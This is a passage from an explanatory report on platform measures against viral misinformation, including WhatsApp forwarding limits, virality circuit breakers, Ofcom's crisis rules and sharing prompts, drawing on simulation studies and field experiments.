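Melo also added fact-checking to the simulation. In each round, every user had a fixed chance of becoming immune to the message. When this chance was 10 percent, the same as the message's virality, far fewer people became infected. But at that rate, more than half of all users are immune after seven rounds, whether or not they have seen the message. The result therefore shows the value of corrections that start sooner and reach more people than those WhatsApp users usually get.

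WhatsApp has offered a search button next to frequently forwarded texts so that recipients can look them up on the web. Some users ask fact-checkers instead. Facta, an Italian fact-checking organisation, opened a WhatsApp account for coronavirus rumours in April 2020 and received more than a thousand reports in a week, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *轉發訊息也要「保持社交距離」 WhatsApp新規*. Facta's director, Giovanni Zagni, thought WhatsApp's new forwarding limit might slow rumours down but wouldn't reduce their reach.

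### WhatsApp's own figures

WhatsApp has published little about the effects of its forwarding limits. It reported that total forwards fell by 25 percent worldwide after its earlier limits (WhatsApp, 2020). The cap had been cut by 75 percent, from 20 chats to five, so most forwards were probably already going to only a few chats.

The effect of the 2020 limit looked larger. TechYes' *WhatsApp says its forwarding limits have cut the spread of viral messages* reports a 70 percent fall in "highly forwarded" messages within weeks, citing TechCrunch. Some of this fall was almost automatic. If people had been sending such messages to an average of three to four chats at a time and now sent them to one, the total would have dropped by about 70 percent without anyone deciding not to forward.

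Neither figure shows how much misinformation disappeared. Nobody outside the chats could see whether the missing messages were false, and WhatsApp said that many people forward helpful information, jokes and prayers. The figures also count forwards, not the people who received them. If a user saved a picture and sent it as a new message, WhatsApp would have recorded one fewer forward even though the picture still spread.

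### Ways around the limits

Users can still forward a message repeatedly, but MacRumors (2020) noted that the 2020 limit made this much more laborious. To reach 300 groups, a user must forward the message twice with a limit of 256, 60 times with a limit of five and 300 times with a limit of one. The extra work may discourage casual users, but perhaps not paid campaigners, and a program can automate it.

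WhatsApp also has broadcast lists, which in 2019 let users send a message to 256 contacts at once. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, has asked WhatsApp to limit these lists to 50 people and two uses a day around elections. It also asked WhatsApp to switch off Communities during those periods and add a step that makes users pause before forwarding.

Saving and reposting a message bypasses the forwarding counter. When a user forwards a photo, the new message points to the same encrypted file on WhatsApp's server, and the count goes up. If the user saves the photo and sends it from the phone's gallery, the app uploads a new file and the count restarts at zero. Encryption prevents WhatsApp from recognising that the two files show the same picture. Copying and pasting a text also resets the count, and AI can now easily reword the text.

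Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Break the Chain*, measured how often copies escape the label. They analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil, and used digital fingerprints to find copies of the same file. Melo's thesis gives more detail on this data, which covers five months around the 2022 presidential election. It identifies 136,924 images, videos and other files that received the "Forwarded many times" label at least once. People shared these files 1,037,113 times in total, and 612,855 of the copies, or 59 percent, had no label. (The thesis also gives a figure of 69 percent, which doesn't match its own counts.)

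Not all of these users were evading the limits. Some copies had no label because they were still early in a chain or on a shorter branch. Some people may also save and resend pictures out of habit. Even among files shared more than 100 times, 14 percent never got the label, and only 31 percent had it on more than half of their copies. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that a message is personal or new.

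### What the limits cover

WhatsApp's strictest limit, which allows forwarding to only one chat at a time, applies to very few messages. Only about 1 percent of the messages that users in India and Brazil donated to researchers had the "forwarded many times" label, which marks messages under this limit, according to Garimella and Chauchard's *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024). Liu and colleagues used a larger set of donated Indian data, with more than five million messages from 5,953 groups between October 2023 and June 2024. Their data came largely from private groups, unlike the data in the earlier studies. Around 1.5 percent of messages with a recorded forward count had reached five forwards. Another 23 percent had between one and four, so the rule that limits forwarding to one group at a time covers far more messages than the one-chat rule.

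A professional fact-checker classified the items with the label from the first three months. Of 2,019 items, 401 were misinformation, 111 were hate speech and 116 were propaganda. At least 1,149 were ordinary content such as greetings, advertising and religious messages, so the limit affected almost three ordinary items for every piece of misinformation. Misinformation was still much more concentrated among these items than one would expect among all messages. The fact-checker didn't classify messages with lower counts, so we don't know how much misinformation the limit missed.

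Harmful items still spread widely. Liu and colleagues estimated that these items reached nearly twice as many people as other items with the label. The researchers assumed that their data covered only about 2 percent of the groups each item passed through, so they had to reconstruct most of its path. The exact ratio is uncertain, but harmful items also spread further than the others when the researchers assumed different percentages.

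WhatsApp's limits were in force throughout this period, so they didn't stop harmful messages from reaching large audiences. Without the limits, those audiences might have been larger. WhatsApp is in the best position to find out. During its six-month test in 2018, when India had a lower limit than other countries, the company could have compared India with the others on how forwarding changed and how many people the most-forwarded messages reached.

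## Slowing fast-spreading posts on social media feeds

Unlike WhatsApp, a public social network can read its users' posts and decides which ones to recommend. A virality circuit breaker relies on both abilities to slow a fast-growing post while reviewers look at it.

### From fast growth to a decision

A typical design has five steps:

1. The platform counts how many people share, like or comment on each post over a moving period, such as the past 12 hours.
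2. The count for one post crosses a threshold.
3. The platform stops recommending that post, though people can still look it up and usually still share it.
4. A reviewer checks it against the platform's rules or sends it to fact-checkers.
5. The platform either resumes recommending the post or labels or removes it.

The Center for American Progress also wanted a label on the post during the wait, while Goodman and Kornbluh wanted to block sharing altogether. They proposed a trigger of 100,000 interactions in 12 hours, but didn't think that one number would suit every case. A false claim that polling stations in one town have closed can do damage long before 100,000 people react to it, so they suggested more refined, location-based triggers for topics such as voting. They also preferred a separate, published trigger for each platform to a common percentage, because traffic varies so much.

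Goodman and Kornbluh wrote that their trigger would have stopped the hydroxychloroquine video of July 2020 within the first few hours. That is optimistic if the video's views doubled at a constant rate. If one viewer in 20 shared or reacted to it, it would have reached the trigger at 2 million views, eight to ten hours after publication by the earlier estimates of its doubling time. Stopping it completely at that point would still have prevented 18 million of its 20 million views, because most of a fast-growing post's audience arrives in the last few doublings. The video would have reached a trigger of 10,000 interactions two to four hours sooner, but far more posts would reach that trigger too, and reviewers would have to look at all of them.

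### What platforms have done

The journalist Casey Newton reported in August 2020 that Facebook was piloting a circuit breaker for some viral posts. That same week, the large platforms quickly contained the sequel to *Plandemic*, a conspiracy film about COVID-19. The first film had drawn more than 8 million views in a week in May before YouTube, Facebook and Twitter removed it. The platforms did better with the sequel because they knew it was coming. A circuit breaker is meant to give similar protection against posts that nobody expects.

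Facebook's system had its best-known test that October, when the New York Post published a story about a laptop said to belong to Hunter Biden, son of the presidential candidate Joe Biden. According to New Public's *Stopping viral toxicity before it starts*, Facebook's "viral content review system" caught the link before it could go viral, and the company presented this as proof that machine learning could react faster than human moderators. The example was awkward because other news organisations later authenticated some of the emails, which meant the system had slowed a story that was at least partly true, weeks before an election.

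In August 2021, a man who threatened to set off a bomb outside the US Capitol streamed live on Facebook for five hours before moderators cut him off. The circuit breaker may not have failed in this case, since a livestream can be dangerous without spreading fast. New Public found that Facebook had said little about the circuit breaker after the laptop story, so it is hard to know how often it worked.

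Around the November 2020 election, Facebook also took temporary emergency steps known as "break-glass" measures, which included reducing the distribution of posts that its systems predicted to be election misinformation. *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (Karami, 2025) describes how Twitter put warning labels on some misleading election tweets and disabled likes and plain retweets for them. Users could still share these tweets if they added a comment. Twitter restricted a tweet after someone had judged it, so the restriction limited further damage but didn't allow more time for that judgment.

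Reddit applies friction to whole communities. Visitors to a "quarantined" community must click through a warning page, and Reddit keeps the community out of search results and recommendations.

Unlike a warning page or a missing retweet button, downranking (showing a post to fewer people) happens inside the ranking system, so users rarely notice it. Karami classifies it as a low-perceptibility intervention. Someone whose post is downranked may see only that it is doing badly and have no reason to appeal, and outside researchers can't tell which posts the platform slowed.

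### What the UK regulator asks for

The UK has come closest to writing such a delay into its rules. In June 2025 its communications regulator, Ofcom, proposed new measures under the Online Safety Act, partly in response to the riots that followed the murders of three girls in Southport in 2024. Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) proposes that platforms prepare for surges of illegal content during a crisis. They would also stop recommending material that showed signs of being illegal until someone had reviewed it.

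The second proposal resembles step 3 of a circuit breaker, but it is triggered by signs that a post may be illegal rather than by how fast the post spreads. A platform would have to hold back a suspicious post even if hardly anyone was sharing it, and could leave a fast-growing post alone if it looked legal. False claims are often legal, so much viral misinformation would fall outside the rule.

Smith (2025), who writes about internet law, pointed out in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* that posts would stay out of recommendations unless moderators found them legal. He argued that duties to detect and block content in advance affect users' freedom of expression, so human rights law requires those duties to be clear and certain. He also contrasted the UK's approach with that of the European Union, whose Digital Services Act bars regulators from imposing general monitoring on platforms.

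The two proposals had different outcomes. Ofcom confirmed the crisis measures in June 2026, and they came into force on 2 November, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. They cover large services with a medium risk of harms such as terrorism, hate or foreign interference, and services of any size with a high risk. Each service should have a written plan for recognising and handling a crisis, and should record afterwards how well it worked. Large services should also give the police a direct line to them during a crisis.

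Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an exceptional event that seriously endangers the public in the UK and is probably linked to a large rise in illegal content or content harmful to children. The definition sets no numerical threshold, and each company decides for itself whether a crisis has begun. As the European Audiovisual Observatory noted, Ofcom recognised that moderators might make more mistakes when balancing speed against accuracy, but it considered the measures proportionate to the danger.

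The rule on recommendations reached Parliament on 16 November 2026, apparently in a narrower form. Ofcom had proposed it for users in general, but the minister's statement mentions only children's feeds (Murray, 2026, in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). Parliament has 40 days to object. If it doesn't, Ofcom can issue the new codes, and they take effect 21 days later.

### Simulating a cut in virality

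Platforms have published so little about their own measures that the most detailed estimate of a circuit breaker's effect comes from a model. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) started with 1.04 billion Twitter posts about the 2020 US election. With dozens of analysts who had tracked false and misleading stories as they emerged, the researchers identified 430 such stories and searched for posts about each. They then picked out events, or periods when discussion of a story rose and fell quickly. Their model fitted 454 events well enough to use, and these events included about 10.5 million posts.

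The model divides each event into five-minute intervals and has three equations:

E[y_t] = exp(α + β × v_(t−1))

v_t = v_(t−1) × δ × e^(−λt) + x_(t−1)

x_(t−1) = log(F_1 + F_2 + F_3 + …)

The first gives the expected number of posts, y, in interval t. It depends on a baseline α and on virality v, which stands for the attention the story is getting. The number β determines how strongly attention turns into new posts. (Neither letter has the meaning it had in the WhatsApp simulation.)

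The second equation updates virality. Part of the old attention carries over into the next interval, and δ sets how much. The λ term shrinks this share as the event ages, because people have already seen the story or moved on to another. New posts add attention x, which the third equation calculates as the logarithm of F, the total number of followers of everyone who posted in the previous interval. A post from an account with a million followers can therefore revive a fading story.

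The researchers estimated these numbers separately for each event, then replayed all the events 500 times with and without various measures. To simulate removal, they stopped all posting about the story after a set time. To simulate a circuit breaker, they multiplied virality by 0.9 in every interval after a set time.

| Measure | Starts after | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything about the story | 30 minutes | 93.8% |
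| Remove everything about the story | 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Cut virality by 10 percent | 4 hours | 45.3% |

Removal ends an event immediately, so the first two results also show how quickly posts accumulated. Roughly 6 percent came in the first half hour and 44 percent within four hours. A platform that took four hours to decide was therefore too late to prevent almost half of the posts.

The third result is the surprising one, because a 10 percent cut achieved about four-fifths as much as complete removal at the same moment, without the platform having to delete anything.

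### Why a ten percent cut compounds

The cut repeats every five minutes and applies to attention that earlier cuts have already reduced. Suppose virality is steady at 50 because 80 percent of it, or 40, carries over into each interval and new posts add 10. (Posts by accounts with about 22,000 followers in total would add this much, since the natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10.) When the circuit breaker starts, virality falls to 0.9 × 50 = 45. In the next interval, 36 carries over and new posts add 10, and the cut reduces the total from 46 to 41.4. After an hour, virality is about 32.5, or 35 percent below where it started.

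The number of posts falls even faster because it depends exponentially on virality. With β at 0.06, the first cut reduces the expected number of posts by 26 percent, and the reduction reaches 65 percent by the end of the hour. Fewer posts also reach fewer followers, which lowers virality a little further, though the example leaves this out.

A "10 percent reduction in virality" is a much stronger measure than showing a post to 10 percent fewer people. In the same model, the researchers represented sharing prompts by reducing everyone's follower count. A 10 percent reduction in follower counts, in force from the first minute, cut posts by only 26.4 percent. The virality reduction cut them by far more, even though it started four hours later.

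The result shows that steadily reducing a growing story's virality can work nearly as well as deleting it, but it doesn't show which settings a platform should use. Nobody has measured what a platform would have to do to lower virality in this sense by 10 percent every five minutes. Suspending recommendations might lower it by less or more than that, depending on how many people find a story through recommendations and how many through accounts they follow.

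### How much depends on coverage

These results also assume that the platform acts on every event. Bak-Coleman and colleagues simulated action against only a fifth of events and found far smaller effects. As a rough estimate, a platform that catches one event in five at random should on average prevent a fifth as many posts. The reduction from a virality cut at four hours would then drop from 45 percent to about 9 percent, and the reduction from removal at four hours would drop to about 11 percent.

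A real circuit breaker might do better than that, because it wouldn't select events at random. The events varied in size by several orders of magnitude, and a growth trigger picks out the biggest, so it could catch a fifth of events and still cover most of the posts.

The researchers thought no single measure would be enough at a realistic strength, so they also simulated combinations of measures. The modest version applied the circuit breaker to 5 percent of events, cutting their virality by 10 percent after two hours, and removed a fifth of those events entirely after four hours. Prompts reduced sharing by another 10 percent. Accounts that Twitter had banned by early 2021 stayed off the platform, and a three-strikes rule removed verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers if they took part in three separate false stories. Together, these measures reduced posts by 53.3 percent.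 A more aggressive version, with a stronger circuit breaker on 10 percent of events, response times cut in half and stricter rules on accounts, reduced them by 63 percent.

The circuit breaker can't have contributed much to the 53.3 percent reduction, because even instantly silencing a randomly chosen 5 percent of events would on average prevent only 5 percent of posts. The prompts and bans must account for nearly all of the reduction. The result is good evidence for combining measures, but little evidence for circuit breakers at the coverage the researchers considered plausible.

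### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include the network of connections between users. It adds every post to one pool of attention, as if any user could pass the story to any other. Real users belong to clusters, and a story can stop spreading in one while it continues in another. The researchers left the network out because Twitter's ranking system determined who saw what, and they couldn't observe it. Guessing at the connections might have introduced errors. But the omission makes the model less useful for judging circuit breakers in particular, since these work by changing the ranking.

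No one has tested the predictions in the field, which would have required Twitter to introduce the measures for some users or places and compare them with others. The researchers instead checked that the model could reproduce past events. Starting from the first five minutes of each event, it produced 10.8 million posts in total, close to the 10.4 million in the data. This supports the model's account of ordinary growth, but it can't show how people would react to a throttle. They might post screenshots or move to another site. The simulation also drew its follower counts from the accounts that had actually joined each event at each moment. A celebrity who shared a story in its sixth hour could therefore still be counted at that hour, even if the circuit breaker had nearly stopped the story from spreading by then.

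The choice of events also limits the findings. The researchers excluded stories about Dominion, a maker of voting machines, because heavy discussion of them lasted so long. They also warned that the model would probably fail for any story with a lot of news coverage. Television can keep such a story going whatever a social network does, so a circuit breaker would probably be least effective against some of the most important falsehoods.

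The model counts posts about a false story, including replies and comments. Some of these presumably said that the story was wrong, and a measure that slows the whole topic slows those posts too. A 45 percent drop in posts also doesn't mean that 45 percent fewer people believed the claim.

### An experiment without reshared posts

Facebook has allowed one relevant field experiment. Guess and co-authors (2023) removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of consenting US users for three months around the 2020 election. Other participants kept their normal feeds.

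Removing reshares from users' feeds greatly reduced the political news they saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less, and they visited fewer partisan news stories. But their political attitudes didn't change significantly, and neither did polarisation (the hostility and distance between supporters of different parties). They also ended up knowing less about the news.

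The loss of knowledge matters for any measure that slows sharing without checking content, because resharing had carried a good deal of accurate news that people didn't replace from other sources.

The unchanged attitudes don't show that circuit breakers are useless. The experiment changed what a limited group of people saw, while the posts went on spreading normally among everyone else. It couldn't show the effect of slowing a post for all users, which would also change how many people see it in the first place. Three months is a short time to shift political views, and attitudes are a poor measure of the harms that circuit breakers are mainly meant to prevent, such as those from posts that promote a dangerous cure or give a false closing time for the polls. Facebook's emergency election measures were also in force for part of the period, so the feeds used for comparison weren't quite normal.

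### Changing the feed or changing the user

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to study effects on a whole network that an experiment on individuals would miss. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, they built a model with one stage for what the platform shows each user and another for whether the user retweets it. They fitted it to retweets of leading politicians and news outlets on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022, and then compared two ways of intervening.

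One approach was to change how people respond, which the researchers simulated with short videos that teach viewers to recognise manipulation and prompts that ask people to think about accuracy. The other approach was to change what people see by switching everyone from a ranked feed to a chronological one.

| Simulated measure | Retweets per user per month | Segregation of audiences |
|---|---|---|
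| Videos about manipulation | −1.6 | Almost unchanged |
| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 | Almost unchanged |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | −0.11 in every simulation, on average |

Segregation here means the extent to which accounts fall into groups with separate audiences, which the researchers measured with a statistic called modularity. The chronological feed also spread each user's attention over more accounts, while the videos and prompts had the opposite effect, roughly a tenth as large. Pisani and colleagues concluded that changing what users see did more for the structure of the debate than changing how they respond.

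That mildly supports circuit breakers, which also work by changing what users see. But the researchers acknowledged that the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the videos and prompts affected only posts from untrustworthy sources, while the new feed affected everything. The model also works in whole months, so it can't show whether slowing one post for two hours makes any difference. And less segregation doesn't necessarily mean less misinformation.

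The effect of suspending recommendations probably also depends on the site. In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) simulated four kinds of social network and compared a chronological feed with one that ranks posts by popularity. The type of feed made no detectable difference on a network divided into separate communities, like Reddit. On networks like Facebook and Twitter, popularity ranking concentrated attention on fewer posts but modestly improved the average quality of what people saw.

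On a network like TikTok, where any post can reach anyone, popularity ranking cut the share of posts that anyone saw from 16.9 percent to 0.2 percent and lowered the average quality of what people saw by 92 percent. The winners were mostly the posts that happened to come first, and their quality varied almost at random from one run to the next rather than being systematically bad.

The real TikTok tailors its recommendations to each user, so it won't behave exactly like the simulated version. Still, the simulation suggests that a circuit breaker helps most where recommendations can make almost any post a hit, and very little where people mainly read communities they have chosen. On the networks in between, suspending popularity ranking for all posts might even lower quality, which is a reason to suspend it only for posts that need checking.

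### Where the market analogy fails

The 2020 proposals took their name and much of their appeal from stock exchanges, whose trading halts depend on three things that social networks don't have.

The stock market's trigger is based on a public number. Anyone can watch the S&P 500 approach a fall of 7 percent and check afterwards that trading halted when it should have. A platform's count of interactions is its own data, and it can change the threshold without telling anyone. Goodman and Kornbluh wanted platforms to publish their triggers, but a published trigger is easier to evade. A threshold for individual posts can also miss a false claim that spreads through many of them, whereas an index combines price changes across the whole market. If twenty copies of a video had 90,000 interactions each, they would total 1.8 million, but none would reach a threshold of 100,000. A platform can count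 them together only if it recognises them as copies or tracks topics, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did with search terms that people kept updating by hand.

If a platform publishes the threshold for suspending a post, a group that wanted to silence a true but embarrassing post could also use fake accounts to push it over that threshold. Fake interactions cost far less than selling enough shares to halt the US market.

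The exchanges have a second advantage, which is that their rule applies to all of them. When the S&P 500 crosses the threshold, nobody can sell the same shares on another US exchange. If Facebook stops a post, people can still share a screenshot of it on X or WhatsApp. Motivated users also find ways around restrictions within a single site. Saeed and colleagues cite earlier research on Facebook's campaign against vaccine misinformation, which found that sceptical content became more misleading and more likely to appear in users' feeds despite sustained removals.

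Regulators could in principle bind all the large platforms, but in the UK companies aren't obliged to follow Ofcom's codes. Following the codes counts as complying with the law, but a company can try to meet its duties in another way. In the United States the obstacle is constitutional. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform regulation at Stanford, told New Public that it would be very complicated for the law to require circuit breakers for harmful speech, since they suppress posts before anyone knows whether the posts are lawful.

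Exchanges also set a time for trading to resume, but neither of the 2020 proposals gave reviewers a deadline. Automatically releasing posts after, say, two hours would keep true posts from being held indefinitely. It would also release every false post that reviewers hadn't reached, so it would work only if the platform had enough reviewers for the number of posts it held.

### What a throttle costs true news

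Delaying posts to limit the spread of false ones also holds back true ones. Suppose a resident films a river breaking its banks, and the number of people who have seen the video doubles every 30 minutes. If a platform stops the video from spreading for two hours, it misses four doublings, so only a sixteenth as many people will have seen the warning by the time the water arrives. Delaying a song or a joke does much less harm, because people can enjoy it just as well the next day.

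Whether a circuit breaker does more good than harm therefore depends on what it catches. Let q be the share of suspended posts that are false and harmful, H the average harm that a delay prevents for each of these, and C the average cost of delaying any other post. The delay is worthwhile on balance if

q × H > (1 − q) × C

If H is ten times C, suspending posts is worthwhile when more than one in 11 is harmful. If H and C are equal, more than half must be harmful. The share of harmful posts caught by a trigger based on growth alone may be far lower than that, because most posts that spread quickly are harmless. Keller noted that a purely numerical cap on virality would limit dangerous lies, but also activist campaigns and the next pop star.

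The Center for American Progress tried to raise q by restricting its proposal to coronavirus posts that resembled known misinformation. This works for old rumours that reappear in a new form, but is less useful for new claims. It can also hold back correct posts that contradict current official advice. US health authorities at first recommended against masks for the public, then reversed their advice in 2020. Before the reversal, a reviewer who followed official guidance might have held back posts recommending masks.

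Platforms could exempt trusted accounts from delays so that official flood warnings go out immediately. But a resident's first video of the flood would still be delayed, and trusted accounts can be wrong too. In a Reuters Institute sample of false coronavirus claims from early 2020, cited by the Center for American Progress, politicians, celebrities and other prominent people made 20 percent of the claims, but those claims drew 69 percent of the engagement. An exemption for prominent accounts would have let those claims spread without delay.

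## Prompts that make people pause before sharing

A sharing prompt leaves the decision to the user, so the platform doesn't have to judge the post or employ anyone to review it. The prompt can appear on any number of posts without delay. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue for such measures in general in *The case against efficiency* (2026), saying that platforms often sacrifice deliberation and trust for efficiency. But a prompt can improve what people share only if they choose better after pausing.

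### Effort, habit and attention

A prompt adds effort, even if only one more tap, and some people will decide not to share. It can also interrupt a habit, since many people share whatever catches their eye without deciding to. And it can turn their attention to accuracy, which they may care about but not have in mind at that moment. Effort alone should reduce the sharing of true and false posts about equally, while attention to accuracy should reduce the sharing of false posts more.

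*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) compared several prompts during the 2022 US midterm campaign. The researchers showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets, two true and two false, and asked whether they wanted to share one from their own accounts. One randomly chosen group went straight to this question, while each of the other groups first faced one of four obstacles or messages. The table gives the sharing rates, calculated from the differences between groups.

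| Before sharing | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet | False tweets among all those shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 28% | 30% | 48% |
| One more confirmation click | 24.4% | No clear change | About 45% |
| Warning that much false news circulates | 16.5% | 38.1% | 30% |
| Link to a fact-check of the false tweets | 14.4% | 22.2% | 39% |
| Request to rate the tweets' accuracy and slant | 13.9% | No clear change | About 32% |

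The extra click did little. The warning improved the mix of true and false tweets the most, because people shared more true ones as well as fewer false ones. Using a model of people's motives, Guriev and colleagues estimated that the measures worked mainly by making people care more about their reputation for sharing reliable news and by making sharing take more effort. Changes in participants' beliefs about a tweet's accuracy hardly mattered, even when they were offered a fact-check.

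Participants saw each prompt once, in a survey where half the tweets were false. Real feeds contain much less misinformation. This difference may not matter, because *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* reports an experiment in which prompts worked when false posts were scarce. But people may stop noticing a warning after seeing it a hundred times.

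### Twitter's two prompts in 2020

In June 2020 Twitter began asking some users to open an article before they retweeted it. Wagner (2020), in *Read before you RT*, described the test as part of an effort to discourage misinformation and encourage more thoughtful communication. That September Twitter announced that people opened articles 40 percent more often after seeing the prompt, and that 33 percent more people opened an article before retweeting it (TechRadar, *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective*, 2020). Twitter planned to extend the prompt worldwide (The Star, *Twitter to prompt users to read an article before they retweet it*, 2020).

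A 33 percent rise could mean that 4 people in 100 opened the article instead of 3, or 80 instead of 60. Twitter also said that some people decided not to retweet after opening the article, but didn't say how many. Nor did it report whether the prompt achieved its purpose of getting users to share fewer false articles.

The second prompt arrived on 20 October, two weeks before the presidential election. Anyone who pressed the retweet button now saw a box inviting them to add a comment and post a "quote tweet" instead. They could still retweet by leaving the box empty, which took one extra tap. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23 percent and quote tweets rose by 26 percent, while sharing overall fell by 20 percent. In November it counted this as a success, reasoning that less sharing overall meant less sharing of misleading information.

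Twitter dropped the prompt on 16 December. Of the additional quote tweets, 45 percent were a single word and 70 percent had fewer than 25 characters, so the company concluded that people weren't adding much thought. Its statement, reproduced by 9to5Mac, also gave the 20 percent fall in sharing as a reason, although the company had treated that fall as a benefit in November. Platforms depend on engagement, so they are likely to abandon a prompt that works mainly by reducing it.

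The prompt doesn't seem to have improved the mix of news either. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, examined more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets. Retweets of these outlets fell by over 15 percent on average, but the drop was no larger for outlets with a poor record of accuracy, and may have been smaller. The drop was about 20 percent for liberal outlets and 5 percent for conservative ones.

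Ershov and Morales attribute the gap to conservative users, who changed their behaviour less when they saw the prompt. They found the same pattern in tweets by college football teams, where politics should hardly matter. Retweets fell less for teams from Republican counties than for teams from Democratic ones. Visits from Twitter to the news outlets' own sites also fell, again more for liberal outlets. A prompt applied equally to every post can therefore shift the political balance of what people see if one side ignores it more.

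Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of affordance on deliberation when retweeting*, looked for signs of thought in the quote tweets of 82,617 US users. People took slightly longer to quote a tweet than before the change, but the average comment shrank from 71 to 67 characters, and the share that gave reasons or evidence fell from 22.8 to 21.5 percent. Users who had often quoted tweets before the change did better than the rest. These figures may have fallen partly because people who would once have retweeted silently now typed a word to get past the box, which would not mean that anyone was thinking less than before.

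The timing makes all these before-and-after figures uncertain. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, the average number of retweets per user rose slightly during the change, from 5.7 to 6.0 a day, although they estimated a fall when they modelled changes within each user. The election probably made some heavy users busier. Zhang and colleagues also counted the change as lasting until 28 December, so their data for the period may include almost two weeks of ordinary retweeting.

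Randomised trials avoid this problem, but the large ones have tested advertisements in the feed instead of a step at the moment of sharing. Lin, Garro and colleagues, in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, showed Twitter users three reminders a day to think about accuracy. Active users who had shared misinformation before became 3.7 to 6.3 percent less likely to share low-quality content. In a parallel trial with 33 million Facebook users, those who had recently shared misinformation were 2.6 percent less likely to share more in the hour after a reminder. These effects are far smaller than those in the survey experiment by Guriev and colleagues. A prompt that appears just as someone presses "share" might do better, because it is harder to scroll past.

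### Friction with a lesson attached

If pausing alone doesn't improve what people share, a platform could use the pause to teach them something. Jahn and colleagues simulated this in a network of 1,000 users, a few of whom have very many followers. Each user sees the 15 most recent posts from the accounts they follow. Each time users act, they are equally likely to write a new post or reshare one from their feed.

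In the model, each post has a quality score and an unrelated engagement score, both between 0 and 1. Users normally choose what to reshare by engagement, so a post's popularity does not indicate its quality. A prompt stops a reshare with probability f. Users may also learn from prompts. Each time they reshare after seeing one, they choose by quality with probability ℓ and by engagement otherwise.

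New posts have an average quality of one-third. Without learning, the average quality of the feeds stays at about that level no matter how many reshares the prompts block. With f at 0.1 and users applying the lesson half the time (ℓ = 0.5), average quality rises to 0.41. If they always apply it (ℓ = 1), average quality reaches 0.47.

More friction than this doesn't help, and much more lowers quality again. At f = 0.1, a prompt stops one in 20 of a user's actions, since only half of those actions are reshares. After 60 actions, about 95 percent of users have seen at least one prompt. Once nearly everyone has learned from a prompt, further prompts mostly stop people from resharing the good posts they have learned to choose. The published version, *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2025), also warns that too much friction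 could be counterproductive.

The correlation between the popularity and quality rankings peaks at only 0.139, where 1 would mean that better posts were always more popular. A more serious weakness is that Jahn and colleagues chose the values of ℓ instead of measuring them. Their model also assumes that one prompt has a permanent effect. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if a short lesson worked, but not whether it does. The experiment by Guriev and colleagues offers some support, since prompts with a message worked better than a click alone, but they seem to have worked by drawing attention to reputation, and that attention may fade faster than knowledge.

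Jahn and colleagues proposed a field experiment in which users about to like or share a post would sometimes have to answer a multiple-choice question about the platform's rules, such as how it defines misinformation. The researchers would compare how much these users and a control group engaged with low- and high-quality posts. Using people's own feeds would be realistic, but the researchers would have to classify every post, and some participants might see no misinformation at all. A prepared feed would solve both problems but would be less realistic.

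The experiment was still planned in November 2025, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025), and no results appear to have come out since. The researchers hoped to work with a large platform and intended to use a simulated one if none agreed.

### Prompts on a real follower network

Furutani, Shibahara and Akiyama (2026), in *The Impact of Micro-level User Interventions on Macro-level Misinformation Spread*, asked how much a prompt of realistic strength would reduce the total spread of a false post. They used a network of 14,991 Twitter users who had each shared at least one link to an unreliable news source in June 2017. The network had about 4.3 million follower links, or almost 290 per user.

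When someone in the model shares a post, each follower who hasn't shared it gets one chance to pick it up from that person. The probability that they do is the post's contagiousness multiplied by the follower's susceptibility, which is the proportion of the follower's own news links that led to unreliable sources. The researchers fitted the model to 288 widely shared posts from 2010, which gave a contagiousness of 0.026 and an average delay of four hours.

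Besides prompts, the researchers tested prebunking, which teaches people to recognise misinformation before they meet it, and notes that add context to a misleading post. They based the strength of each measure on earlier surveys of people's willingness to share false content.

| Measure | Fall in willingness to share | Users affected | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 14.3% | Everyone | Before the post appears |
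| Prebunking | 20.4% | One in five | Before the post appears |
| Context notes | 34.2% | Everyone who hasn't yet shared | After 80% of the expected spread |

Each measure alone reduced the number of users who eventually shared the post by only 5 to 10 percent. All three together reduced it by about 18 percent. Strengthening each measure by ten percentage points raised the combined reduction to about a quarter. Reaching more users with prebunking and adding notes somewhat earlier also raised it to about a quarter. Making all these changes raised it to about 30 percent.

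Furutani and colleagues also derived a threshold for spread. A post keeps spreading if its growth factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The growth factor is roughly how many times larger each round of sharing is than the one before. It depends on how contagious the post is, how susceptible each user is and how the users are connected, so susceptible users who are also well connected raise it most. Mathematically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of sharing probabilities between users.

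A prompt that lowers everyone's susceptibility by 14.3 percent multiplies the growth factor by 0.857. It can stop a post whose factor was 1.1, but not one whose factor was 1.2 or more. A fairly contagious post needs a much larger reduction in susceptibility. In the simulations, even when contagiousness was slightly below the estimated level, susceptibility had to fall by 30 to 60 percent to reduce the spread by 20 to 30 percent.

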